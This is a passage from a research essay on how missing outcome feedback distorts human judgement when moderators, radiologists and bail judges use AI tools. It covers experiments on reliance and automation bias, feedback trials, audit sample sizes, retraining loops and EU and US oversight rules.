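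The remaining moderators will see a larger share of contentious posts. Suppose moderators would disagree about 1,400 of 10,000 posts, and a model takes over 8,000 of the clear ones. Of the 2,000 posts left for people, 1,400 (70%) are contentious, compared with 14% before. Moderators would agree with auditors less often even if their judgement had not changed, and a manager who compared this year's quality scores with last year's could wrongly conclude that they had become careless.

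AI models are not reliable on disputed comments either. Alipour and colleagues gave six models each community's rules and asked them whether to approve or remove comments. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on comments that human moderators had not disputed and about 0.51 on those they had. Guessing would score about 0.5. Newer models may do better, but no model can reliably match a "correct" answer that depends on which moderator acted last.

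*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared models that process both images and text. Two models given the same full policy usually made the same decision, and when they disagreed, they tended to rely on different rules. Two of the researchers judged which model had applied the policy better in each disagreement. They preferred one model in 51% of cases, so neither was clearly better at applying the policy.

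Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models with similar training may share a misreading. An earlier study, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), found kappas of only 0.22 to 0.27 among automated systems that detect offensive comments. Those systems had no common policy, so the closer agreement between current models may come as much from shared instructions as from better judgement.

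Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also use AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models remove posts and label the audit sample, the audit will miss any error they share. Human auditors could catch it, but only if they label the posts before seeing the model's label. The auditors' readings of the policy then matter far more than before, because a mistake built into a model can affect every post it checks rather than just one moderator's cases.

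## Does AI advice make the lack of feedback worse?

A moderator who works with a model has to judge the model as well as the post, usually without learning whether either judgement was right. Judges who use risk scores and radiologists who use AI flags are in the same position for many of their cases. Experiments suggest that when nobody checks a tool's answers, its users often judge how good it is by how closely those answers match their own.

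### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three online experiments in which people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. In the first two experiments, the first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. In all three, the last 10 were ones the pilot participants had felt unsure about, and the researchers used these to measure reliance, meaning how far people's final answers followed the model's advice.

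The 301 people in the first experiment never learned whether the model was right. The researchers made three versions of it, which matched most people's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 cases, but each version was right on 14 of the 20. This was possible because most people were confidently wrong about six of the cases. The version that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes, while the version that agreed least made six different ones.

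All three versions gave identical advice on the last 10 cases, yet people relied more on the version that had agreed with them more, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also thought that version was more accurate and competent.

In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Reliance then depended on accuracy, and earlier agreement had no significant overall effect. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations:

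| Comparison | How often final answers matched the model | How often people switched after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| High or low agreement, accuracy unknown | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 80% or 50% accuracy, after people saw the figure | 0.39 | 0.32 |

These effects are modest. With a difference of 0.34, a random person from the high-agreement group would rely on the model more than one from the low-agreement group about 60% of the time.

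The third experiment began with only 12 cases, and the researchers varied how sure people felt about the cases on which they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced people's reliance on the model if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they felt sure of, but made no significant difference if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure of. People who feel unsure of their own judgment may therefore ignore a useful warning. This result is less certain because Lu and Yin analysed only 308 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

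### What agreement can reveal

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. If the person and the tool make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

agreement = (0.7 × tool's accuracy) + (0.3 × tool's error rate)

For a tool with 95% accuracy, this is 0.665 + 0.015, or 68%.

| Tool | Accuracy | Agreement with the person |
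|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 68% |
| Independent | 70% | 58% |
| Independent | 50% | 50% |
| Copies the person's errors | 70% | 100% |

The tool that always agrees with the person adds nothing. The best tool disagrees in 32% of cases and is right in about 89% of those, but it would not help a person who always kept their own answer.

The formula works only if the person knows how far the tool's mistakes overlap with their own. Without that knowledge, 68% agreement could mean the tool is anywhere from 38% to 98% accurate. Its accuracy would be 38% if the person was right in every disagreement, and 98% if the person was wrong in 30 of every 32 disagreements.

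Agreement is a better guide to a tool's accuracy for people who are usually right, and they need advice least. Someone with 90% accuracy would agree with the independent 95% tool in 86% of cases and with the independent 70% tool in 66%, a gap of 20 points instead of 10. Someone who is right half the time would agree with any independent tool in half of cases, however accurate the tool is.

When the outcome is rare, agreement can be high even if the tool is useless. A radiologist who recalls 3% of women would agree 97% of the time with software that never flagged anyone. A moderation model trained on moderators' own labels probably shares some of their mistakes, so it is closer to the last row of the table.

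Agreement from an AI tool can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether police would rearrest convicted defendants within three years. The researchers had two models that were equally accurate overall but gave opposite predictions on some hard cases. They chose which model's prediction to show so that the tool agreed with each participant on one, five or nine of ten hard cases.

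Participants who received no outcome feedback rated their confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale after five agreements with the tool than after one. Nine agreements seemed to raise it slightly more, though this could be chance. Participants who learned each outcome showed no such effect. On the hard cases, people were right only 45% of the time, so agreeing with the tool was poor evidence that their answer was correct.

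Agreement had little effect on reliance in this experiment, unlike in Lu and Yin's. This may be because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases that people found hard, where people had less reason to judge the tool by their own answers. The experiment also divided its participants among 18 conditions, so it could have missed a small effect. The finding about confidence is more worrying for judges. A judge who tends to detain the same people as the tool could become surer about those detentions, and would never see an outcome that showed one was mistaken.

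### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Agreement can give people a clue to accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a chosen answer. On the first four, the assistant was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant adopted its answer.

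The 123 participants in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 people to see the correct answers or not. Its fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who adopted the assistant's answer gave up a correct one. Some of these participants read only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation.

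| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adopted the answer after four right answers | Adopted the answer after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: conversation, sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3: hint, sure and right | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3: hint, sure and right | No | 19% | 16% |

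When people got feedback, they relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong, but without feedback they relied on both kinds of assistant about equally. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it does not show that people preferred the assistant that had been wrong.

In the second experiment, people without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not change what they did on the fifth question. In the third, during the first four questions, 81% of people who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer when it argued for a true one, and 48% did when it argued for a false one. They could resist some bad arguments on questions they felt sure about, but they did not become warier of the assistant afterwards.

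A lack of feedback did not clearly build trust either. In the second experiment, people's reliance on the assistant showed no systematic change from question to question. Under constructivist coding, they might have been expected to count every unchecked answer as a success and rely on the assistant more each time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the assistant starts high and falls only when people see the assistant fail. Four short conversations may be too few to show what happens over years of use.

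The fourth experiment compared AI assistants with human advisers, using 386 people from an online research panel, some of whom played the advisers. All the decision-makers saw the correct answers. On the first question where they disagreed with their adviser, 83% adopted the adviser's answer when it came from an AI and 50% when it came from a person. By the fifth question, 90% adopted the AI's answer if it had been right four times, and 55% if it had been right twice and wrong twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance.

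Even accurate feedback about a tool can lead people to accept its next mistake. In the third experiment, 67% of people who had seen the assistant succeed four times switched from a correct answer to its wrong one, compared with 38% of people who used the same assistant but never saw the correct answers. The feedback gave people good reason to trust the assistant in general but didn't help them recognise when it was wrong.

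None of these experiments recruited people for their professional expertise. The first three used undergraduates, who knew far less about the questions than a judge or radiologist would know about their own cases. Jones and colleagues arranged the first four questions so that every participant had answered two correctly and every assistant agreed with the participant on two. Participants therefore couldn't learn anything about the assistant from its agreement with them, but a professional who is usually right could learn something.

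Real tools are rarely wrong every time, and few present arguments for their answers. The hints are closer to a risk score or an AI flag, and people followed them much less often. But feedback had a similar effect with hints, since people who did not see the correct answers treated good and bad hints about the same.

### Outcomes compared with explanations

Developers often try to make AI tools more trustworthy by explaining their predictions. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared such explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the chance that a couple would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates, either overall or for that couple. Some learned what the couple decided.

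The researchers measured how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's. For example, someone who started at 40%, saw an AI estimate of 80% and finished at 60% had moved half the distance. Outcome feedback increased this movement by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller, less reliable effects. Neither improved accuracy much, even though the AI was on average more accurate than the participants. Greater trust may have improved predictions for some couples and worsened them for others.

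Feedback raised reliance on the AI in Ahn and colleagues' experiment, but in Fogliato and colleagues' rearrest experiment it left people matching the tool less often. The difference makes sense because Ahn and colleagues used an AI that was better than the people it advised. In the rearrest experiment, the two models gave opposite predictions on each hard case, so whichever one participants saw was wrong about half the time. If people start with too little trust in a good tool, missing feedback can also keep them from correcting that mistake.

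### When decisions become training labels

The cases so far involve a tool that stays the same while its users learn about it or fail to. But a company may train its next model on the decisions people made with the current one. The users' mistakes then carry over into the next model, which is trained on decisions the current model influenced.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, analyse this loop by comparing a tool's accuracy with the accuracy of people using it. Those people's decisions become the training labels for the next model, so the next model is better if they are more accurate than the tool and worse if they are less accurate. Accuracy stops changing when people with the tool are exactly as accurate as the tool alone, which may happen at a high or low level.

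Accuracy can settle at a low level, as in this invented example. Suppose moderators correct 25% of a model's errors but also overturn 10% of its right decisions. Also suppose, as Sühr and colleagues do, that each new model is as accurate as the decisions it learned from.

| Round | Model alone | Moderators using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 79% |
| 3 | 79% | 77% |
| Eventually | 71% | 71% |

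In this example, a simple formula gives the final accuracy:

final accuracy = share of errors corrected ÷ (share of errors corrected + share of right decisions overturned)

Here the model's accuracy would settle at 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or about 71%. A model that started at 50% would improve to the same level. If moderators corrected half of the errors and overturned only 5% of the right decisions, accuracy would settle at about 91%.

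The company might not notice the decline. Moderators would override about 12% of the model's decisions in the first round and 14% at the end. The company tests each new model against the moderators' labels, so each would score as well as the last. To detect the decline, someone would have to compare a sample of decisions with the truth.

If moderators had complete automation bias and accepted every AI decision, a model that began at 60% would stay at 60%. Radiologists who passed over unmarked lesions showed a milder form of this bias, though in breast screening, biopsies and later diagnoses can still correct errors.

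Sühr and colleagues did not see a decline in their own experiment. They analysed 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed it. Participants had three minutes to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. A computer can find the best possible answer, so the researchers could score every attempt. People working alone reached 90.9% of the best value on average. Others received suggestions from one of six models, which reached between 72% and 92% of the best value.

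People with the worst model reached 89.4%, slightly below those with no help, though this difference could be due to chance. People with the best model reached 92.6%. Judging by these results, a company that started with any of the six models and kept retraining would have ended up at around 92%. The experiment therefore did not produce the poor outcome, which remains a theoretical possibility.

The experiment also made good decisions easier than moderation does, because participants could see the total value of both their own solution and the model's suggestion before submitting. They still sometimes submitted the worse of the two. A moderator has no such number for a post. The researchers also tested six fixed models and worked out the effect of retraining from the results, without training new models on participants' answers.

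The loop is strongest where human decisions are the only labels. A bail tool that learns from missed hearings has something other than judges' decisions to learn from, although its records have gaps. A mammography model can learn from biopsies, but if its developers count every woman with a normal reading as healthy, it may learn to miss the same cancers as radiologists. Moderation models are the most vulnerable to the loop because the only label available is often a person's interpretation of the rule. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify decisions, or training only on cases where there is good reason to think the decision was right. A platform could also train on the labels moderators gave before they saw the model's answer, although these would still include the moderators' own mistakes.

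### When a tested tool fills the gap

AI advice can also draw on outcomes that its user doesn't know, because developers can pool the records of many judges or radiologists. Someone with 70% accuracy who always followed a tool with 95% accuracy would be right 95% of the time, even without seeing any outcomes.

Such a person does not need feedback on each case if someone else has measured the tool's accuracy and reported it. Lu and Yin's second experiment supports this, because people who were given a single accuracy figure judged the tool by that figure instead of by how often it agreed with them.

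In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most received advice from an AI that was 80% accurate. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar people. All three kinds of information improved performance. Confidence scores and accuracy for similar people also helped participants judge when to follow the AI. But everyone learned after each decision whether they had been right, so the experiment suggests that reported accuracy is useful alongside feedback but did not test whether it can replace feedback.

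A reported accuracy figure can also mislead people when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model flags 90% of posts that break a rule and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a test where 10% of posts break the rule, it makes 90 correct flags and 45 false ones per 1,000 posts, so two-thirds of its flags are right. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rule, it makes 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so about 15% are right. A moderator who relied on the test figure would accept far too many flags, even though the model recognised violations as well as before.

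AI advice makes missing feedback less harmful when someone has measured the tool against real outcomes in similar cases, repeats the check after updates and gives users the results. It also helps if the tool makes different mistakes from its users, provided that they don't take disagreement as a sign that the tool is wrong. Advice makes missing feedback more harmful when users can judge the tool only by whether it agrees with them, or when the tool learns from decisions it has already influenced.

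Breast screening can meet the favourable conditions, because trials and cancer registries supply outcomes that individual radiologists don't see. Bail courts can meet them in part, but a judge who sees only an accuracy figure may not realise that it leaves out defendants who were held in jail. A moderation platform can report only how often a model agrees with the platform's auditors, which is close to accuracy only when the rule is clear.

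## Does giving decision-makers feedback correct their errors?

If missing outcome feedback causes lasting errors, supplying it should reduce those errors. Several researchers have tested this by giving feedback to some people and withholding it from others. The results depend on the task and the kind of feedback, and decision-makers who receive accurate information do not always act on it.

### Trainee doctors

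In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, all in at least their fourth year of study. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing between four conditions and "no abnormality". CT scans had confirmed the correct answers. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third received the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback, and 116 interns finished.

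| Results on the 10 new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +8 points | −1 point | −4 points |
| Fit between confidence and accuracy (R²) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

R² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely confidence and accuracy follow a straight line. The higher values after feedback suggest that interns' confidence predicted their accuracy better than before, though still poorly. With about 40 interns in each group, the difference between 0.05 and 0.19 could be due to chance. R² is also an incomplete measure of calibration, because interns whose confidence was always 30 points too high would have an R² of 1.

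The gap between the interns' average confidence and accuracy shrank mainly because they made better diagnoses. Their accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and their confidence by about 6. Staal and colleagues say it is unclear whether feedback improved the interns' confidence estimates or only their accuracy. An intern could become more accurate at reading X-rays without getting better at judging which of their readings might be wrong.

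Telling interns only whether their answer was right helped about as much as giving them a full explanation, which is encouraging for hospitals that can return results but have no time to teach. However, the interns were beginners and took the test immediately after the feedback. On difficult X-rays, R² was 0.02 or less in every group, though the test included only two.

Feedback helped less in a study of doctors diagnosing harder cases. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, gave 69 doctors training in general practice 12 written cases, and showed about half the doctors the correct diagnosis after each case. Accuracy was 43% with feedback and 42% without it. Overall, feedback did not significantly change how well the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy. The two groups were about equally overconfident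 when they were wrong, but the feedback group was more underconfident when they were right. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the doctors more cautious about all their diagnoses, including the correct ones.

The two experiments also differed in how much participants could learn from one case about the next. The interns saw four examples of each answer during training, so they could learn what a collapsed lung looks like. The 12 written cases each had a different diagnosis, including scarlet fever, heart failure and pregnancy. Knowing that the last patient had heart failure is little help in diagnosing a patient with a rash. Feedback on a common kind of tumour may therefore help a radiologist more than feedback on a rare one.

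### Overconfidence and an ignored equation

Someone who uses a risk score is in a position closer to that of participants in the three experiments in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005). Participants predicted whether real survey respondents, described as possible jurors, thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. They had five facts about each respondent, such as age and how often the respondent attended religious services. Many could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. The equation was right for 74% of people whose data wasn't used to build it.

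In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 people for practice and then 60 more as a test. Half the students learned the true answer after each practice case, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy or overconfidence in the test. Students with access to the equation were right 65% of the time whether or not they had received feedback, and their average confidence was 76% or 77%. They looked at the equation in fewer than half the cases.

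In the second experiment, all 148 paid participants received outcome feedback. Some also saw bar charts comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, but the charts did not reduce overconfidence either. Others had to stop after every 40 practice cases and consider how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. They consulted the equation more in the test but were just as overconfident.

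In the third experiment, 75 students practised on 60 cases without learning any individual outcomes. Half of them then saw a chart of their results and had to state from memory their average confidence, their accuracy and how far they should adjust their confidence. The computer would not let them continue until they got the answers right. The equation became available only in the test that followed:

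| Results in the test | No chart | Chart with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

Both groups were equally confident, but the second was less overconfident because it used the equation more and was right more often. In a separate check without the equation, the questions lowered confidence from 75% to 71% and left accuracy about the same.

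So a summary that people had to think about worked, although feedback on 120 individual outcomes had not. One reason may be that single outcomes are misleading when even good predictions are often wrong. Sieck and Arkes cite earlier research suggesting that people change their approach after a mistake, even if that approach was the best one available. Outcome bias could similarly lead a judge to abandon a sound approach after a sensible release ends badly.

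Even in the group that answered the questions, people thought they had been right in 54% of the cases where they disagreed with the equation, about 34 points too high. The researchers tested everyone in a single session, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit would last.

### Test sets, case reviews and peer learning

Radiologists can get fast feedback by practising on test sets of old mammograms with known results. In the British PERFORMS scheme, readers in the national screening programme judge sets of about 60 difficult examinations, then compare their answers with the known results and their colleagues' answers. If a set included 20 women with cancer, a reader who normally sees 30 cancers a year would see eight months' worth in one sitting.

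That concentration of cancers helps readers learn what cancer looks like, but makes test sets a poor guide to how confident they should be. If a faint pattern appears in 60% of cancers and 5% of healthy breasts, it would appear in 12 women with cancer and 2 without in the test set, so 86% of women with the pattern would have cancer. Among 5,000 women in ordinary screening, it would appear in 18 with cancer and about 250 without, so only 7% of women with the pattern would have cancer. A reader who treated the pattern as equally suspicious in both settings would recall far too many women from screening. Readers also know that they are taking a test, and may search more carefully than they would in routine work.

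Reviews of interval cancers use real misses, but hindsight bias can distort them. A service can reduce this bias by mixing the old images with images from women who stayed healthy, and asking reviewers to read them all without knowing which are which. The original reader could also take part, which would be fairer feedback than being shown the image with the tumour already circled.

In peer learning, a more informal approach, radiologists submit cases that they or their colleagues got wrong, along with some good catches, and discuss them as a group without grading the person who wrote the report. Some departments have adopted it in place of reviews in which colleagues score a sample of one another's reports. People may be more willing to share mistakes if they aren't scored. But cases chosen because they are instructive cannot show how often mistakes happen. A radiologist who attended a year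 of meetings about missed cancers might start recalling more women even if their own recall rate was already too high.

### What judges learn from appeals

Judges regularly get one kind of feedback, when a higher court reverses their decision. In Norway, courts randomly assign cases to both trial judges and appeal panels, and some panels are more inclined to reverse than others. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, used this random assignment to measure how judges respond to reversals. After a panel changed a sentence, the trial judge became more likely to impose prison in later cases if the panel had been harsher, and less likely if it had been more lenient.

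The judges responded more when their initial beliefs were weaker and when the reversal was a stronger signal, as they should if they were learning rationally. But they overreacted compared with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. In a hypothetical example, a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the appeal court generally favours prison for a certain offence. If it does, 70% of its panels will impose prison, and if it doesn't, 30% will. After one panel imposes prison, the judge should raise the estimate to 70%. A judge who started at 10% should raise it only to about 21%. A judge who went from 50% to 90% would be overreacting, by treating one panel's opinion as if it were nearly the whole court's.

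These results show that experienced judges change their decisions in response to feedback, but it is less clear why. A judge might come to agree with the appeal court, or might only want to avoid the embarrassment of another reversal.

A judge who is reversed also learns what senior judges think, not whether the sentence prevented a crime. Appeal judges may disagree with each other, just as a platform's second reviewer may disagree with the first when a user appeals a removal. Cohen and Dehejia found in *Judges Judging Judges* that in the United States since 2000, an all-Democratic appeal panel has been about 9 percentage points more likely than an all-Republican one to reverse a trial judge nominated by a Republican. The average reversal rate was 39%. Reversals therefore depend partly on which panel hears the case, so an American judge can't assume that every reversal corrects an error.

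### Reports for bail judges

Two trials have set out to give bail judges information about their own decisions. Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, registered a trial with about 50 judges in Texas, half of whom would receive reports. It was due to run from October 2020 to the end of 2022. The William T. Grant Foundation names the four counties as Harris, Bexar, Travis and Dallas, and describes emails to judges every month or two with links to two kinds of report:

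- a public report card showing how many people the judge detained, the average cash bail and the racial gaps in both
- a private report showing the judge's release rate and the share of released defendants who were not rearrested, with separate figures by race and for defendants under 25, plus advice on reducing disparities

The same judges receive both the public card, which changes their incentives, and the private report, which gives them outcome data, so the trial cannot show which one caused any change in their decisions.

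The Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *Harris County Felony Pretrial Detention Report* (2025) is an example of a public report card on judges. One judge's gap between Black and white defendants in jail because they could not afford bail was among the best 25% in the county, but his gap between Hispanic and white defendants was in the worse half. Such rankings only compare judges with each other, and all of them may be detaining too many people.

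The later trial was designed to test feedback on outcomes without publicity. *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York* (Dobbie and Yang, 2022) describes a plan to send private reports to half of about 180 judges in New York State, Dallas County and Bexar County. These reports would count a release as a success if the defendant came to court and avoided rearrest for three months. The trial was due to run from March 2023 to March 2025.

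A trial with more judges can detect smaller effects. If judges' release rates vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a simple comparison of 25 judges with 25 others would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points. With 90 judges in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points. Researchers can detect smaller differences by adjusting for each judge's earlier decisions, but a trial of 50 judges could still miss a worthwhile effect.

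There appear to be no published results from either trial. Their registry entries contain none, and in May 2026 neither Dobbie's *Working Papers* page nor Yang's list of publications included a paper on either trial.

According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities in rates of defendant release* (2026), Dobbie told an audience at Brown University in January 2026 about a five-year experiment in two court systems, which may be one of these trials. The researchers surveyed judges about their release rates and about how often white and nonwhite defendants got into trouble before trial. They then gave the judges training, their own release rates and accurate statistics on racial disparities in their court. Many judges had been wrong about their own decisions, and the information largely corrected their beliefs. But neither their decisions nor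 the racial gap in release rates changed. The article does not name the courts.

This experiment comes close to separating the effect of missing information from that of incentives, and the result supports the sceptics. It changed what judges believed without changing who would be blamed for a failure, and the judges kept making decisions as before. If they had been releasing fewer nonwhite defendants only because they misunderstood the facts, correcting their beliefs should have narrowed the racial gap in release rates.

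But the newspaper account of the talk gives no effect sizes or margins of error. The statistics it describes were mostly about the judges' own decisions, not about which released defendants had failed. A judge who learns that she releases 70% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants still doesn't know which of those releases were mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether information reduces racial gaps than on whether knowing outcomes helps judges rank defendants by risk.

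The private reports in the registered trials come closer to testing the second question. But overall success rates for each race can hide bias, and a judge can't tell from them which reasons for release were good.

### How many cases an audit needs

An institution that wants to know how often its staff are wrong can re-examine an audit sample, a random set of decided cases. The number of cases depends on the error rate and on how precise the answer should be:

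cases needed = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²

Estimating an error rate of 5% to within 1 percentage point, at the usual 95% confidence level, requires 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01², or about 1,825 cases. A margin of half a point requires four times as many, about 7,300. The total number of decisions hardly affects the sample size, so a platform that makes ten million decisions a month needs about the same sample as one that makes a hundred thousand.

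Checking 1,825 posts at two minutes each would take about 61 hours. That is little work for a platform but far too much to repeat for each moderator. If a manager checks 100 of one moderator's decisions and finds 5 mistakes, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%, so ranking moderators by such figures would mostly reward luck.

The audit also has to cover cases on which nobody acted. Suppose moderators make 100,000 decisions, removing 10,000 posts and leaving up 90,000. One in ten removals is wrong, as is one in a hundred decisions to leave a post up. The table compares two ways of choosing 1,825 posts:

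| How the platform chooses posts | Removals checked | Posts left up checked | Margin for removals | Margin for posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all decisions | 183 | 1,642 | 4.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Half from each kind of decision | 912 | 913 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |

Splitting the sample gives a much better estimate for removals and only a slightly worse one for posts left up. To get the overall error rate, the platform must then weight each result by the total number of decisions of that type. This gives 1.9%, whereas the unweighted error rate in the split sample is 5.5%.

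Auditing more posts makes the measured error rate more precise, but it doesn't correct for auditors' mistakes. If moderators are wrong about 5% of posts and auditors independently mislabel 5%, the audit will find an apparent error rate of about 9.5%, because it counts an error whenever only one of them is wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

Audits measure error rates, but other remedies are better at teaching individuals or testing how they use AI:

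| Remedy | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of cases acted on and dismissed | The error rate for each kind of decision | The truth, where auditors can offer only an opinion | Reviewers' time, or medical tests |
| Seeded cases with known answers | Whether a person catches a particular kind of error | How common that error is in real work | Preparing convincing cases |
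| Automatic follow-up | What happened in a person's own cases | Outcomes that the decision prevented | Linking records and protecting privacy |
| Recording a judgement before showing the AI's | Whether the advice changed the decision | Whether the change was right, until an outcome arrives | An extra step in every case |
| Registry | Missed cases across many services | Little about one person's skill | Years of waiting |

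Seeded cases are cases with known answers that an institution mixes into a person's ordinary work. They are well suited to testing for automation bias, because the institution can include cases in which the AI is wrong. About 61 mammograms with known cancers would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points. A radiologist reading 5,000 women's mammograms a year would take two years to see that many cancers in ordinary work. The seeded cases must look real and be rare enough that people don't start to expect them. Staff also need to know that the practice exists, or they may feel that managers are trying to trap them. A court cannot add invented defendants to a bail list, but it could use them in training.

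Recording a person's judgement before they see the software's output shows what they would have decided without it, which follow-up alone cannot do. A service can then compare that judgement with the final one on the same case. If, for every 100 cancers, the software led a radiologist to dismiss 9 they had first noticed and catch 3 they had missed, the service would need about 260 cancers for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. One radiologist would take almost nine years to read enough cancers, compared with about 30 years if each cancer were read only with or only without the software. Ten radiologists could collect the 260 cancers in under a year.

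People who record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may stick to their first judgement out of pride, or put less effort into it because they know the AI's answer is coming. A service could limit these problems by recording first judgements only in a random sample of cases.

The most natural remedy for judges' releases and radiologists' recalls is to report the outcomes back to them automatically, since someone already records those outcomes. The reports should include successes, because judges already hear mainly about failures. When a judge detains a defendant, the court can only estimate what would have happened on release, using cases decided by more lenient judges. Moderators' decisions have no later event to follow up, so their main options are audits and seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers mixed into their normal work.

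### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must help those people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to monitor how the system works. Under Article 72, the supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

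These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including some tools for judges and some assessments of reoffending risk. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Content moderation is not on the Act's list.

None of the three articles requires anyone to tell the person who made a decision how it turned out. Performance information goes mainly from the organisation using the system to its supplier. A radiologist could be trained on automation bias, have full authority to override the software, and never learn which of their overrides were right. But a supplier that took Article 72 seriously would need follow-up data on missed cancers, and a hospital that had gathered the data could also give them to its radiologists with little extra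 work.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have a similar duty. The FDA can also order studies of some devices after they go on sale. Reporting works best for events that someone notices at the time. When the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, nobody could suspect the device until someone retrieved the old images and checked what the software had shown.

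The American rules on reporting mammography results to each physician come closer to personal feedback, but they predate current AI and don't require comparing readings made with and without it. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules provide an equivalent for American bail judges. The AI Act doesn't govern American courts, and the FDA's rules don't apply because a risk score is not a medical device.
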